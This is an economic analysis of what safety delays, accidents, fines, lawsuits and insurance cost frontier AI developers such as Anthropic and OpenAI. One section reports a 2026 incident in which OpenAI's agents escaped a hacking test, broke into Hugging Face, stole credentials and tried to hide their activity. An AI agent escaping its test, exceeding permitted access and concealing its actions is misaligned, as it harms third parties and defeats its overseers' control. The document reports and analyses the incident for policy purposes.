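Developers in the race model also earn nothing from customers until the takeoff period ends. A real developer that moved computing power from research to customers would have more to sell immediately, so it would lose less by slowing down. But it would lose more if customers prefer the newest model. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* includes customers, but it models a single developer under a regulator, with no race. In that model, if customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, the extra safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the lower-risk case.

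Neither paper includes lawsuits, fines or damage to a developer's reputation. In the modeled race, a developer's only reason for caution is that a catastrophe would destroy its business. Gan therefore compares the incentive to win the prize with the incentive to avoid a shared catastrophe, and leaves out most of the commercial reasons for safety that Askell and colleagues describe. Adding them could slow the race considerably or hardly at all, depending on how much of an accident's cost the developer bears.

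Researchers could check one figure from Gan's calculation, the value of a month's lead. In the baseline, a month's lead must be worth about 2.5 percent of a developer's expected payoff, through better odds of winning the prize. For a developer that expects to be worth $1 trillion (an invented figure), that is $25 billion a month. In the lower-risk case, his figures imply only about 0.3 percent, or roughly $3 billion a month. If a month's lead were worth much less than this, the prize could not explain why developers race as fast as Gan assumes. To race that fast, they would have to be less worried about catastrophe than they are in his model.

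### What society would pay to reduce the risk

Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which doesn't include the lives of everyone else. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, counts those lives but not the developers' profits. His answer provides a benchmark for what companies spend on safety.

US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). How much of this to spend depends on how much risk the money would remove. If *s* is the share of income that society spends on reducing the risk, Jones shows that the best choice satisfies

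*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *δ* is the risk of extinction, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption. *η* is the effectiveness of spending, measured as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones starts with deliberately low values of 1 percent for *δ*, 180 for *v* and 0.01 for *η*. The right-hand side is then 0.018, so society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

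In his full model, spending becomes less effective as it grows. The baseline assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, or about $13,000 per person a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 0.5 percent, the best policy is to spend 8.3 percent of GDP a year.

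Jones is uncertain about these values, so he runs the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The initial risk, for instance, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2 percent. Across the runs, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the runs and zero in 33 percent.

Spending nothing is the best choice when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Jones gives an approximate test that multiplies three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and the value of removing that risk, measured in years of GDP. If the result is below 1, society should spend nothing. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. With an initial risk of 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it is 0.3.

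These results cover only people alive today. If Jones adds a future generation as large as the present population, average spending rises to 18.4 percent of GDP. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, for which he has no data. He assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99 percent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely, and the 8.1 percent average depends heavily on that assumption. His argument that some spending is worthwhile is more secure than any particular estimate of the amount.

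The same arithmetic shows how far private and social incentives can differ. Removing a 1 percent risk of death for about 340 million Americans would be worth $34 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion that cared only about its own value would pay at most $10 billion to remove the same risk. Its managers may also care about their own lives and other people's, but they have little financial reason to spend more.

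A developer with no rivals would have the same $10 billion limit. If developers spend far less on safety than Jones recommends, most of the shortfall could therefore arise because the harm falls on other people, and researchers could not attribute all of it to racing pressure.

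## What a delay costs a developer

A safety measure costs a developer the number of weeks it delays release multiplied by the value of each week, plus staff, computing power and any sales lost because the measure makes the product work less well. The delay includes only time the measure adds. If testing takes three weeks, but engineers would have spent two of those weeks preparing the release anyway, the testing delays release by one week.

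The value of time is the hardest part to estimate. In Gan's baseline, a month's delay reduces a developer's expected gain by 2.75 percent, of which 0.25 points come from lateness and 2.5 from worse odds of winning the prize. Outsiders can now check part of that figure for Anthropic, which published detailed accounts in autumn 2026.

### A month's delay to the whole business

AI companies often report their sales as a run rate, which is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a year. A company that had $2 billion in revenue last month has a run rate of $24 billion.

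Suppose that a delay moves a company's whole revenue path back by one month, so that each month it earns what it would have earned the month before. Take a company that earns $1 million in December and $1 million more in each later month, reaching $5 million in April. From January to April it earns 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = $14 million. With the delay it earns 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = $10 million. It loses April's $5 million and repeats December's $1 million, so it is $4 million worse off. In general,

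revenue lost = (run rate at the end − run rate at the start) / 12

Anthropic's run rate was reportedly about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts a $2 trillion valuation at roughly 31 times July's annualised revenue, which implies the same July figure. The company later disclosed run rates of about $71 billion for the end of September and $81 billion for the end of October, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The table applies the formula to all three periods, in billions of dollars.

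| Period | Run rate at the start | Run rate at the end | Revenue lost to a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 to end of July 2026 | 9 | 65 | 4.7 |
| End of 2025 to end of September 2026 | 9 | 71 | 5.2 |
| End of 2025 to end of October 2026 | 9 | 81 | 6.0 |

The starting figure is the least certain, but Anthropic's accounts make it plausible. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives revenue of $4.585 billion for 2025, of which $1.163 billion came in the first half. Revenue in the second half was therefore about $3.4 billion, an annual rate of about $6.8 billion, and sales were rising fast.

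Anthropic's actual revenue for the nine months to September 2026 was $33.24 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Losing $5.2 billion would have cut that by about 16 percent.

These figures are an upper bound on the revenue lost during the period if a delay only postpones sales, because they assume that everything behind Anthropic's growth waited a month, including new models, new customers and new data centres. But a company that is still growing when the period ends would continue to lose revenue afterwards. If the run rate eventually levelled off at $200 billion (an invented figure), a one-month delay starting from a run rate of $9 billion would cost $15.9 billion in total. If some customers moved to a rival during the delay and never came back, the company would also lose their business every year.

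### A month's delay to one model

Delaying a single model costs much less, because customers can keep using the older ones. Suppose Anthropic released seven models between the end of 2025 and July 2026, and each added an equal share of the $56 billion rise in its run rate. Each model then added $8 billion a year, and releasing one a month late would have cost a twelfth of that, or $670 million. Delaying all seven by a month would have cost $4.7 billion, as before.

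New models probably did not cause all the growth. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers who spent $100 with Anthropic a year earlier were spending about $900 by September 2026. Some may have moved to better models, and others may have found more uses for the models they already had. If new models caused half of the growth, the cost of delaying one by a month falls to $330 million. A week's delay therefore costs between $77 million in revenue, if new models caused half of the growth, and $154 million, if they caused all of it. The $100 million a week invented for this report's earlier examples was about the right size.

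Anthropic's third quarter offers some evidence of what happens when a developer falls behind. Its revenue grew by 145 percent in the second quarter and about 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a period when its models compared less well with its rivals'. He writes that users disliked several of its releases, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. He also mentions claims that customers use less AI in the third quarter.

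Even so, quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion, so a few weak months slowed Anthropic's growth without reversing it. If revenue had grown by 145 percent again, it would have been $11.4 billion higher, but that is a poor estimate of the cost of falling behind, because few companies could keep up that growth under any conditions. In October the run rate rose by $10 billion, after rising by an average of $3 billion a month in August and September. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and had also cut its Opus prices by 20 percent, and either change could have helped.

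### From revenue to profit

A company that sells less also avoids some costs, so it loses less profit than revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 19 percent for the second quarter, up from minus 13 percent in the first. The adjusted figure excludes share-based pay and some charitable donations. At 19 percent, $4.7 billion of revenue yields about $0.9 billion of profit.

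That average probably understates the loss, because many costs stay the same when sales fall. Computing costs equaled 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and The Indian Express notes that the company must pay for much of its capacity whether or not customers use it. Losing $4.7 billion of revenue would lower profit by $2.1 billion if computing costs fell in proportion to sales and other costs stayed the same, and by the full $4.7 billion if no costs fell.

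Under the same two assumptions, a week's delay to one model would cost between about $35 million and $154 million. A developer that would lose $5 billion in an accident would gain from another week of testing only if it cut the risk of an accident by at least 0.7 to 3 percentage points. If an accident would cost the developer $50 billion, the necessary reduction would be only a tenth as large.

Fixed bills add to the pressure for speed, though they don't make a one-month delay decisive. Anthropic had $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September, or about $5.9 billion a month. It held about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Even with no revenue, that would cover almost two years of commitments at this rate, before salaries and other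 costs. Anthropic tells investors there is a risk it could default, but that would take a long period of disappointing sales. A smaller developer with less cash could be at risk of default much sooner.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion. If Anthropic expects to gain that much, Gan's 0.25 percent for lateness is $3.75 billion for each month of delay, within the earlier estimates' range of $2.1 billion to $4.7 billion. The agreement is partly luck, because Gan discounts future profits at only 3 percent a year. At 10 percent, closer to what investors might require from a risky company, receiving all future profits a month late would cost about $12 billion.

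Gan's other 2.5 percent comes to $37.5 billion a month. The revenue calculation does not support a figure that large. A cost that large would have to come from a lasting loss of position, such as customers who never return or a rival that automates its own research first. A month may also be worth more in Gan's takeoff period than it was in 2026.

### How long a lead lasts

A month's delay matters more if the leading developer keeps its advantage for a long time. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests of language models into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

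Leads have become short. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes at the top between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks per model. Some companies held the lead for longer than their individual models did, because they replaced their own leading models. The scores have margins of error, and some of the changes may reflect differences too small for customers to notice.

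Someone who thinks racing pressure is strong can point out that a four-week delay would use up more than half of a seven-week lead. Suppose a rival will release a better model on a fixed date seven weeks away, and having the best model until then brings in an extra $50 million a week. Delaying release by four weeks would cost the developer $200 million, and delaying it by seven would cost the full $350 million.

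Someone who thinks the pressure is weak can reply that a seven-week lead can't be worth very much. The developer will soon lose first place even if it hurries, and can regain it with its next model. Customers who take months to choose a supplier may hardly notice who was ahead in a particular week.

The value of a lead therefore depends on how quickly customers arrive and leave, as well as on its length. A short lead produces a large and lasting gain only when customers arrive quickly and then stay. If they arrive quickly but soon leave, each week in front earns money without creating a lasting advantage. A week makes little difference when customers arrive slowly, even if they are also slow to leave.

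Anthropic's customers are free to leave. About 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who paid by usage, and Muppidi and Hirsch write that many have no long-term contract. Usage can also shift quickly. According to Yeni Şafak, open models, which anyone can download, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April.

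Spending moved much less, with Anthropic still receiving nearly two-thirds of the money Vercel's customers spent on AI models. This suggests developers sent cheap, simple work to open models and kept paying Anthropic for harder tasks. More than half of Anthropic's larger customers also used both its developer platform and at least one of its applications in the third quarter, compared with about 30 percent at the end of 2025. Customers that rely on several of a company's products have more to change if they leave.

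PitchBook's analyst note *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) argues that the cost of switching protects Anthropic better than its test scores do, because businesses have built its coding tool, Claude Code, into their systems for checking and releasing software. This is an investment analyst's opinion, and the note's estimate that leads on tests have a half-life of six to 12 months looks too long compared with Epoch AI's data. If the argument about switching is right, developers with existing customers can survive a delay more easily, but every developer has a reason to reach new customers first.

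Competitors that catch up also limit how long a developer can charge a high price. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Yeni Şafak. If an open model of equal quality will appear on a fixed date, a developer that delays its release by a month loses a quarter of the time before customers can download an equivalent for free. Epoch AI reports in a separate analysis that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven months on average. If every American developer delayed by a month, they would lose about a seventh of that average lead.

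All of these figures describe released models. A developer that uses an unreleased model to speed up its own research could have a longer lead than the public scores show, and that lead could be valuable before it brings in any sales.

### How long testing takes

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to evaluate its latest models, down from several months. Some testers of the forthcoming o3 model had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests.

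The newspaper's sources were people familiar with the testing, and OpenAI did not dispute that the testing periods had become shorter. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into the work, though shorter tests are not always less thorough. Automation can run the same questions faster, but it may not replace weeks of skilled people looking for unexpected problems.

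For a company with Anthropic's 2026 sales, cutting a model's testing delay from eight weeks to one would be worth between about $250 million and $1.1 billion, using the range for a single model. When OpenAI tested GPT-4, it had fewer sales to lose and almost no competitors with a comparable product. The fall in testing time since then would therefore be expected if racing pressure had grown, although better testing methods could explain part of it.

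Developers can also delay a model before testing begins. Anthropic disclosed that it had put off the initial training of one advanced model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. But the company also acknowledges in its prospectus that new models could develop too quickly to leave time for evaluation and safeguards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This could happen if AI systems did more of the work of building their successors, because each week of testing would then delay more progress.

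### Staff and computing power

Outsiders can use totals in Anthropic's accounts to work out what a given safety effort would cost. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026. If 5 percent of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year (both figures are invented), the total would be $265 million a year, about as much as it would cost to delay one model by two to eight weeks.

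Computing power costs more. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expenses rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies a total of about $18.8 billion. The 5 percent share that Gan assumes for safety research would have cost $940 million over the nine months, and 20 percent would have cost $3.8 billion.

The real cost could be higher when computing power is scarce, because a chip running safety experiments cannot serve customers or train the next model. It could be lower if the company has spare capacity it must pay for anyway.

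In July 2023 OpenAI made the best-known public promise of this kind, pledging 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The pledge didn't cover computing power acquired later, so its share of the total would shrink as OpenAI grew. If the total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2 percent of it. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the research in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share. The pledge is not reliable evidence of what OpenAI spends on this research today.

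Estimates of staff numbers also come mostly from outsiders or former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people there working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. The count depends on who qualifies as a safety researcher, because training a model to follow instructions may improve its safety, its usefulness or both.

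Published safety ratings do not fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+ in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the highest grade of any company. The index grades companies on their policies and conduct, so a company could raise its grade at little cost by publishing more information, or spend heavily on research that barely changes its grade.

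### What safety does to the product

The "alignment tax" is the performance a model loses through safety training. Some studies have found almost none. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained using people's ratings. People preferred answers from a trained version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The trained models did worse on some academic tests, but mixing in some of the original training material removed most of the loss. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to build GPT-3.

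OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a similar result. Across a set of exams, the model averaged 73.7 percent before this kind of training and 74.0 percent after it. Developers have a commercial reason to do this training, as they do for other work on reliability.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained open reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, which made them worse at reasoning. The size of the loss depended heavily on the training examples, so a developer with good methods might avoid most of it. The models were also much smaller than those of the frontier developers.

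The cost is easier to see for safeguards outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, describes a system that screens users' requests and the model's answers, mainly to block help with chemical, biological and other weapons. In automated tests, the system cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's restrictions from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. If running a model costs $100 million a month, that adds nearly $24 million a month for as long as the model is on sale. A follow-up in January 2026 described a much cheaper version that refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary requests, so cost estimates can be badly out of date within a year.

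Enforcing rules against misuse directly reduces sales. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found were breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, more than twice the cost of delaying one model by a month. This range overstates what stricter safety enforcement would cost, because some of these customers broke only commercial terms and others might have stayed and followed the rules. Blocking them would also have freed computing power for other customers. Still, The Indian Express reports that Anthropic keeps earning money from such customers while it investigates them, so a slower investigation brings in more revenue.

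## What a developer loses from harm and gains from a safe reputation

In 2026, delaying one model by a week would have cost a company of Anthropic's size between about $35 million and $154 million in profit. Whether a week of testing was worth that much depends on the private loss, *L*, from the accidents it would prevent. Much of this loss would never be billed directly, because it comes from customers leaving and regulators adding conditions over several years. Economists often estimate such losses from share prices, since investors have a reason to add up the future costs as soon as they hear of an accident.

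### How an event study works

An event study estimates what an event cost a firm by comparing its actual share price with the price expected without the event. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion admits to an accident and its shares fall by 3 percent that day, while the whole market falls by 1 percent. If the developer's shares usually move one and a half times as far as the market, they would probably have fallen by 1.5 percent without the accident. The remaining 1.5 percent is the abnormal return, and multiplying it by the firm's value gives an estimated cost of $15 billion.

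Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025) used this method in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* to study 776 news reports of cyberattacks on US-listed firms between 2012 and 2022. They estimated each firm's expected return from how its shares moved with the market, with the gap in returns between small and large firms, and with the gap in returns between firms with low and high share prices relative to book value. The estimate used 250 trading days ending 50 days before the report, so that the attack could not affect it. They then averaged the abnormal returns across all the reports for each day and added up these daily averages over longer periods.

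On the day of the report, shares fell by an average of 0.15 percent more than expected, a loss of $309 million for the average firm, which was worth $206.2 billion. The table shows four periods centred on that day. The last column gives approximate 95 percent confidence intervals for the average, calculated from the paper's test statistics.

| Period | Abnormal return | Loss for a firm of average value | 95 percent range |
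|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | −0.15% | $309 million | Loss of $30 million to $590 million |
| 3 days | −0.30% | $619 million | Loss of $70 million to $1.2 billion |
| 11 days | −0.39% | $800 million | Gain of $230 million to loss of $1.8 billion |
| 21 days | −0.19% | $390 million | Gain of $950 million to loss of $1.7 billion |

Over 11 days or more, the ranges include zero because ordinary share price movements build up and hide the effect of the attack, so the results do not show whether the shares recovered.

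The dollar figures are rougher than the percentages because they come from multiplying the average percentage loss by the average firm value. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion loses 1 percent and a firm worth $99 billion loses nothing. Multiplying the average loss of 0.5 percent by the average value of $50 billion gives $250 million per firm, but the true average loss is $5 million.

The average three-day loss of 0.30 percent would take $4.5 billion off Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, close to the $5 billion assumed in earlier examples. But the worst-hit firm in the sample lost 28 percent in three days, which for Anthropic would be about $420 billion. With a loss that large at stake, a week of testing would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of an accident by as little as 0.01 to 0.04 percentage points.

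Investors reacted more strongly to severe attacks and to reports in prominent media such as the Financial Times and CNN. They also reacted more strongly to a firm's first attack than to later ones. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali suggest that firms reassure investors by replacing managers and changing policies after the first attack. If investors treat AI accidents the same way, a developer has the most to lose from its first widely reported accident.

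### Failures of AI products

Cyberattacks usually come from outsiders, so they may be a poor guide to what happens when a company's own AI does harm. *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' value. Share prices fell more at small firms than at large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones.

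The researchers also found that failures of accuracy had the largest effect, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness. This fits the argument that markets punish unreliable products most. An unfair product may mainly harm people who never chose it, such as job applicants whom an employer's software rejects.

The ranking is less certain than the overall effect, because 120 failures split among four types average only 30 each. It is also based only on past failures, so the safety failures could include a faulty product that injured someone, but not a disaster on the scale that worries many AI researchers.

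### Why the method fits frontier developers poorly

An event study needs a share price, which OpenAI lacks because it has postponed any public listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic planned to list in November 2026, but the method Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali used requires about 300 trading days of earlier prices, so nobody could apply it to Anthropic until about the start of 2028.

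Google's parent company and Meta have long been publicly traded, but selling AI models is a small part of their business. A loss of $5 billion is less than 0.2 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company, and an unrelated 1 percent movement in its share price would be six times as large. Researchers can average out such movements across hundreds of events, but frontier developers have not had hundreds of serious accidents.

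The method could also miss damage to the whole industry. Suppose an accident lowers the stock market by 2 percent and the responsible developer's shares by 3 percent. If the developer's shares normally move in line with the market, an event study will attribute only 1 percentage point of the 3-point fall to the accident.

For a private company, the nearest substitute is the valuation investors accept when it raises money. But these valuations may be months apart, and a lot of other news can arrive in between.

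### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models when they escaped the test and reached the open internet. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that, while trying to complete the test, about 700 agents broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide their activity. A later lawsuit alleges that the agents stole credentials, uploaded malicious files to Hugging Face and entered parts of the systems that run its services, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

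The attack was public and serious, and OpenAI acknowledged it, so it is a useful test of how much a frontier developer loses from an accident. The table shows what is known about OpenAI's business afterwards. Most of the figures come from journalists' unnamed sources.

| Measure | Reported figure | Change | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September | $10 billion | Up nearly 50% on the previous quarter | An unnamed person |
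| Operating loss, July to September | $10.9 billion | Up from $10.1 billion | An unnamed person |
| Paying ChatGPT users | About 100 million | Up slightly on the previous quarter | Press accounts of a presentation to investors |
| Run rate, end of September | Close to $50 billion | Not reported | OpenAI's finance chief, in an interview |
| Run rate, end of November | About $50 billion | Flat since September | Unnamed people |
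| Valuation in a funding round | $1.25 trillion | Down from $1.4 trillion | Press reports |

The Straits Times and The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* both report the quarterly revenue, but each relied on one unnamed person, possibly the same one. The loss and the number of users come from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which relays other outlets' reporting. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) adds that OpenAI was running nearly 20 percent below its own forecasts.

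### Why growth does not show that the attack cost nothing

OpenAI's revenue rose after the attack, but the cost of the attack is the difference between that revenue and what OpenAI would have earned without it. The Information attributes the growth to demand for newer models and business products, and The Straits Times also mentions aggressive price cuts. If the attack reduced OpenAI's sales that quarter by 5 percent, revenue without it would have been about $10.5 billion, and growth would have been about 57 percent instead of 49 percent. Nobody outside the company could detect a loss of that size from the published figures.

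Comparing OpenAI with a rival helps a little. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 percent in the same quarter, so OpenAI did not fall behind as it might have if many customers had left in protest. But OpenAI released a popular model in September, which could have hidden a loss. And if the attack made businesses more nervous about AI in general, it would have slowed both companies' growth, and comparing them would not reveal that effect.

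The bad news later in the autumn is equally weak evidence that the attack was costly. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a commentary based on a Wall Street Journal report, says the Journal's sources blamed the flat sales on a disappointing model, GPT-6.2. The funding round's valuation fell by $150 billion at the end of October, more than three months after the attack. A more likely reason for the fall is that investors had learned earlier that month that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion, not the $70 billion they had heard in September.

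These figures rule out a collapse in OpenAI's sales, but not a loss of several hundred million dollars. Revenue also doesn't include the cost of investigating the attack or of the pauses in OpenAI's work that followed. A different accident could reduce sales much more. The break-in was at Hugging Face, and most of OpenAI's customers could keep using its products as before. Those customers would have had a stronger reason to leave if the agents had stolen data from them.

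### What a safe reputation is worth

Data from OpenRouter, which sells developers access to many companies' models, suggest that customers respond quickly to a model's quality. According to Freedom Bunker, OpenAI received about 20 percent of what businesses spent on OpenAI and Anthropic models through OpenRouter in January 2026. Its share reached nearly 60 percent in the weeks after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. Many customers therefore moved to OpenAI within a few months of the attack, and left when its products impressed them less.

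If safety reputations affected OpenRouter's customers at all, better models and lower prices easily outweighed the effect. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy. A bank choosing a supplier for several years may care more about a developer's safety record, because leaving would be harder.

Even if Anthropic's reputation for safety brought in only 1 percent of its July run rate, that would be $650 million of revenue a year, as much as Anthropic would lose by delaying one model by about four to eight weeks. If it released a model every month, that revenue would offset only two to five days of delay for each.

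A good reputation can also increase the loss from an accident. Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found that share prices fell further after a cyberattack if the firm had strong data privacy policies, which they attribute to investors' sense of betrayal. If they are right, a developer known for safety has more reason than a less trusted rival to prevent accidents, but also more reason to hide them.

### Lawsuits

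In September 2026, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the group wants a court order barring OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission and from using unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The group argues that OpenAI is responsible because it switched off safeguards against hacking and gave its agents tasks they could not solve as intended. OpenAI says the case is completely without merit.

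The plaintiff is the group, not Hugging Face, and it says the attack harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money to educating regulators and the public. Whatever the court decides about that claim, the case could affect how much developers expect to lose from later accidents. Lotz notes that a California law passed in 2025 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. A developer that expects courts to enforce this law has a larger *L* than one that expects to blame its agents.

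A court order could cost a developer more than damages would. The day before the group sued, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further. For comparison, a one-month delay to Anthropic's whole business in the first seven months of 2026 would have cost it up to $4.7 billion in revenue. If a court had a 1 percent chance of granting a request that would cause a $4.7 billion loss, the expected cost would be $47 million.

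### Fines

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act caps the European Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose AI models at 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.585 billion, so a fine in 2026 could be no more than about $138 million. Delaying one model by one to two weeks would have lost it about as much revenue.

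Because the limit depends on the previous year's sales, it is low relative to the current sales of a fast-growing company. The $138 million is about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's run rate in July 2026. The limit will rise in 2027. If Anthropic's sales continued at October's rate for the rest of 2026, its sales for the year would be about $53 billion and the maximum fine would be $1.6 billion. OpenAI expected sales of roughly $35 billion for 2026, which would allow a fine of about $1.05 billion.

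A fine of this size could persuade a developer to run inexpensive tests or file the documents the law requires. It adds little incentive to prevent a disaster, because the maximum is the same whether the harm is $2 billion or $2 trillion. Legal minimum standards can work even when fines are small, if a company cannot sell its product without meeting them. In Tsoy's model of a supply chain, requiring a minimum level of safety raises spending on it, but a strict requirement can reduce profits so much that the provider leaves the market.

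### The cap on private loss

A company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. If a developer worth $1.4 trillion causes $10 trillion of harm, its owners bear at most 14 percent of it. If it causes $100 trillion, they bear at most 1.4 percent.

The cap affects some precautions more than others. Suppose the developer could halve the harm from the disaster, for instance by helping hospitals and power companies prepare for it. If the disaster happened, this would save society $5 trillion but save the owners nothing, because the remaining $5 trillion of harm would still wipe out the company. A developer that cares only about its own value therefore has some reason to prevent such a disaster but no reason to limit the damage.

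Victims would probably receive much less than $1.4 trillion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the assets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly software, brands and staff expertise. These lose much of their value if the company fails, and employees can leave for a competitor because California does not enforce noncompete agreements. The owners still lose their investment however little the victims receive, so the low resale value of the assets does not weaken their reason to avoid a disaster. They have less reason to be careful if they expect the government to rescue the company.

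### What insurance covers

Insurance can pay victims when a company cannot, but current policies cover mainly small accidents. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the problems seen so far, such as false information from a model. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. They also limit the payout per claim. With a $5 million limit per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total even if a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits.

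Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance cover, which would pay for 0.2 percent of a $10 trillion disaster. He concluded in 2025 that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay a $20 billion bill themselves, but that it would probably bankrupt many smaller developers and could bankrupt OpenAI. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion at the time, and by mid-2026 it also had enough cash to pay. For the richest developers, the limit on what they can pay now matters mainly in disasters that cost much more than $20 billion.

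Trout doubts that this limit is the main reason developers take too little care. He thinks the race for market share and managers' overconfidence matter more, and that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not act much differently if the law made each company hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. He may be right about the causes, but this example is a poor test of them, because a company that sets $20 billion aside still owns the money, whereas an insurance premium is a cost every year.

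Insurance encourages care only if careful companies pay less for it. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of a $20 billion accident, and its insurer charges the average loss of $200 million. If the developer halves the risk and the insurer halves the premium, the developer saves $100 million a year. But if the insurer cannot tell that the risk has fallen, the premium stays the same and the developer has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

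Trout would require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then share the cost of the others' accidents and have a reason to check their precautions. The scheme could make developers take account of losses only up to its coverage limit.

### A liability large enough to stop a race

Fear of a shared disaster may not stop a race, as the example of two firms racing to build AGI showed. David Tan's model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much extra liability it would take to stop one. In the model, two rivals can each deploy AGI, which is worth *A* to its owner, costs *I* to deploy and has a chance *s* of being safe. If it is not safe, each rival loses *D*, whichever of them deployed it.

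In the simplest case the winner takes the entire prize. The one that deploys first expects to receive

*s* × *A* − (1 − *s*) × *D* − *I*

and the other expects −(1 − *s*) × *D*. The loss from disaster cancels out, so a rival will deploy as soon as *A* is greater than *I* / *s*.

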